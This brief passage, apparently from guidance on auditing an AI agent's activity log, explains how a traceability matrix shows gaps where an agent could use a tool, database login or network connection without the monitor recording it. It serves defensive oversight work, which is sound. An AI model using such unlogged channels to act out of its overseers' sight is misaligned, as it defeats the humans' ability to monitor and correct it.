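The columns of the traceability matrix can show where the log has gaps. Every tool, the database login and the network connection each need at least one event. If a column has none, the agent can use that tool or permission without the monitor recording it.
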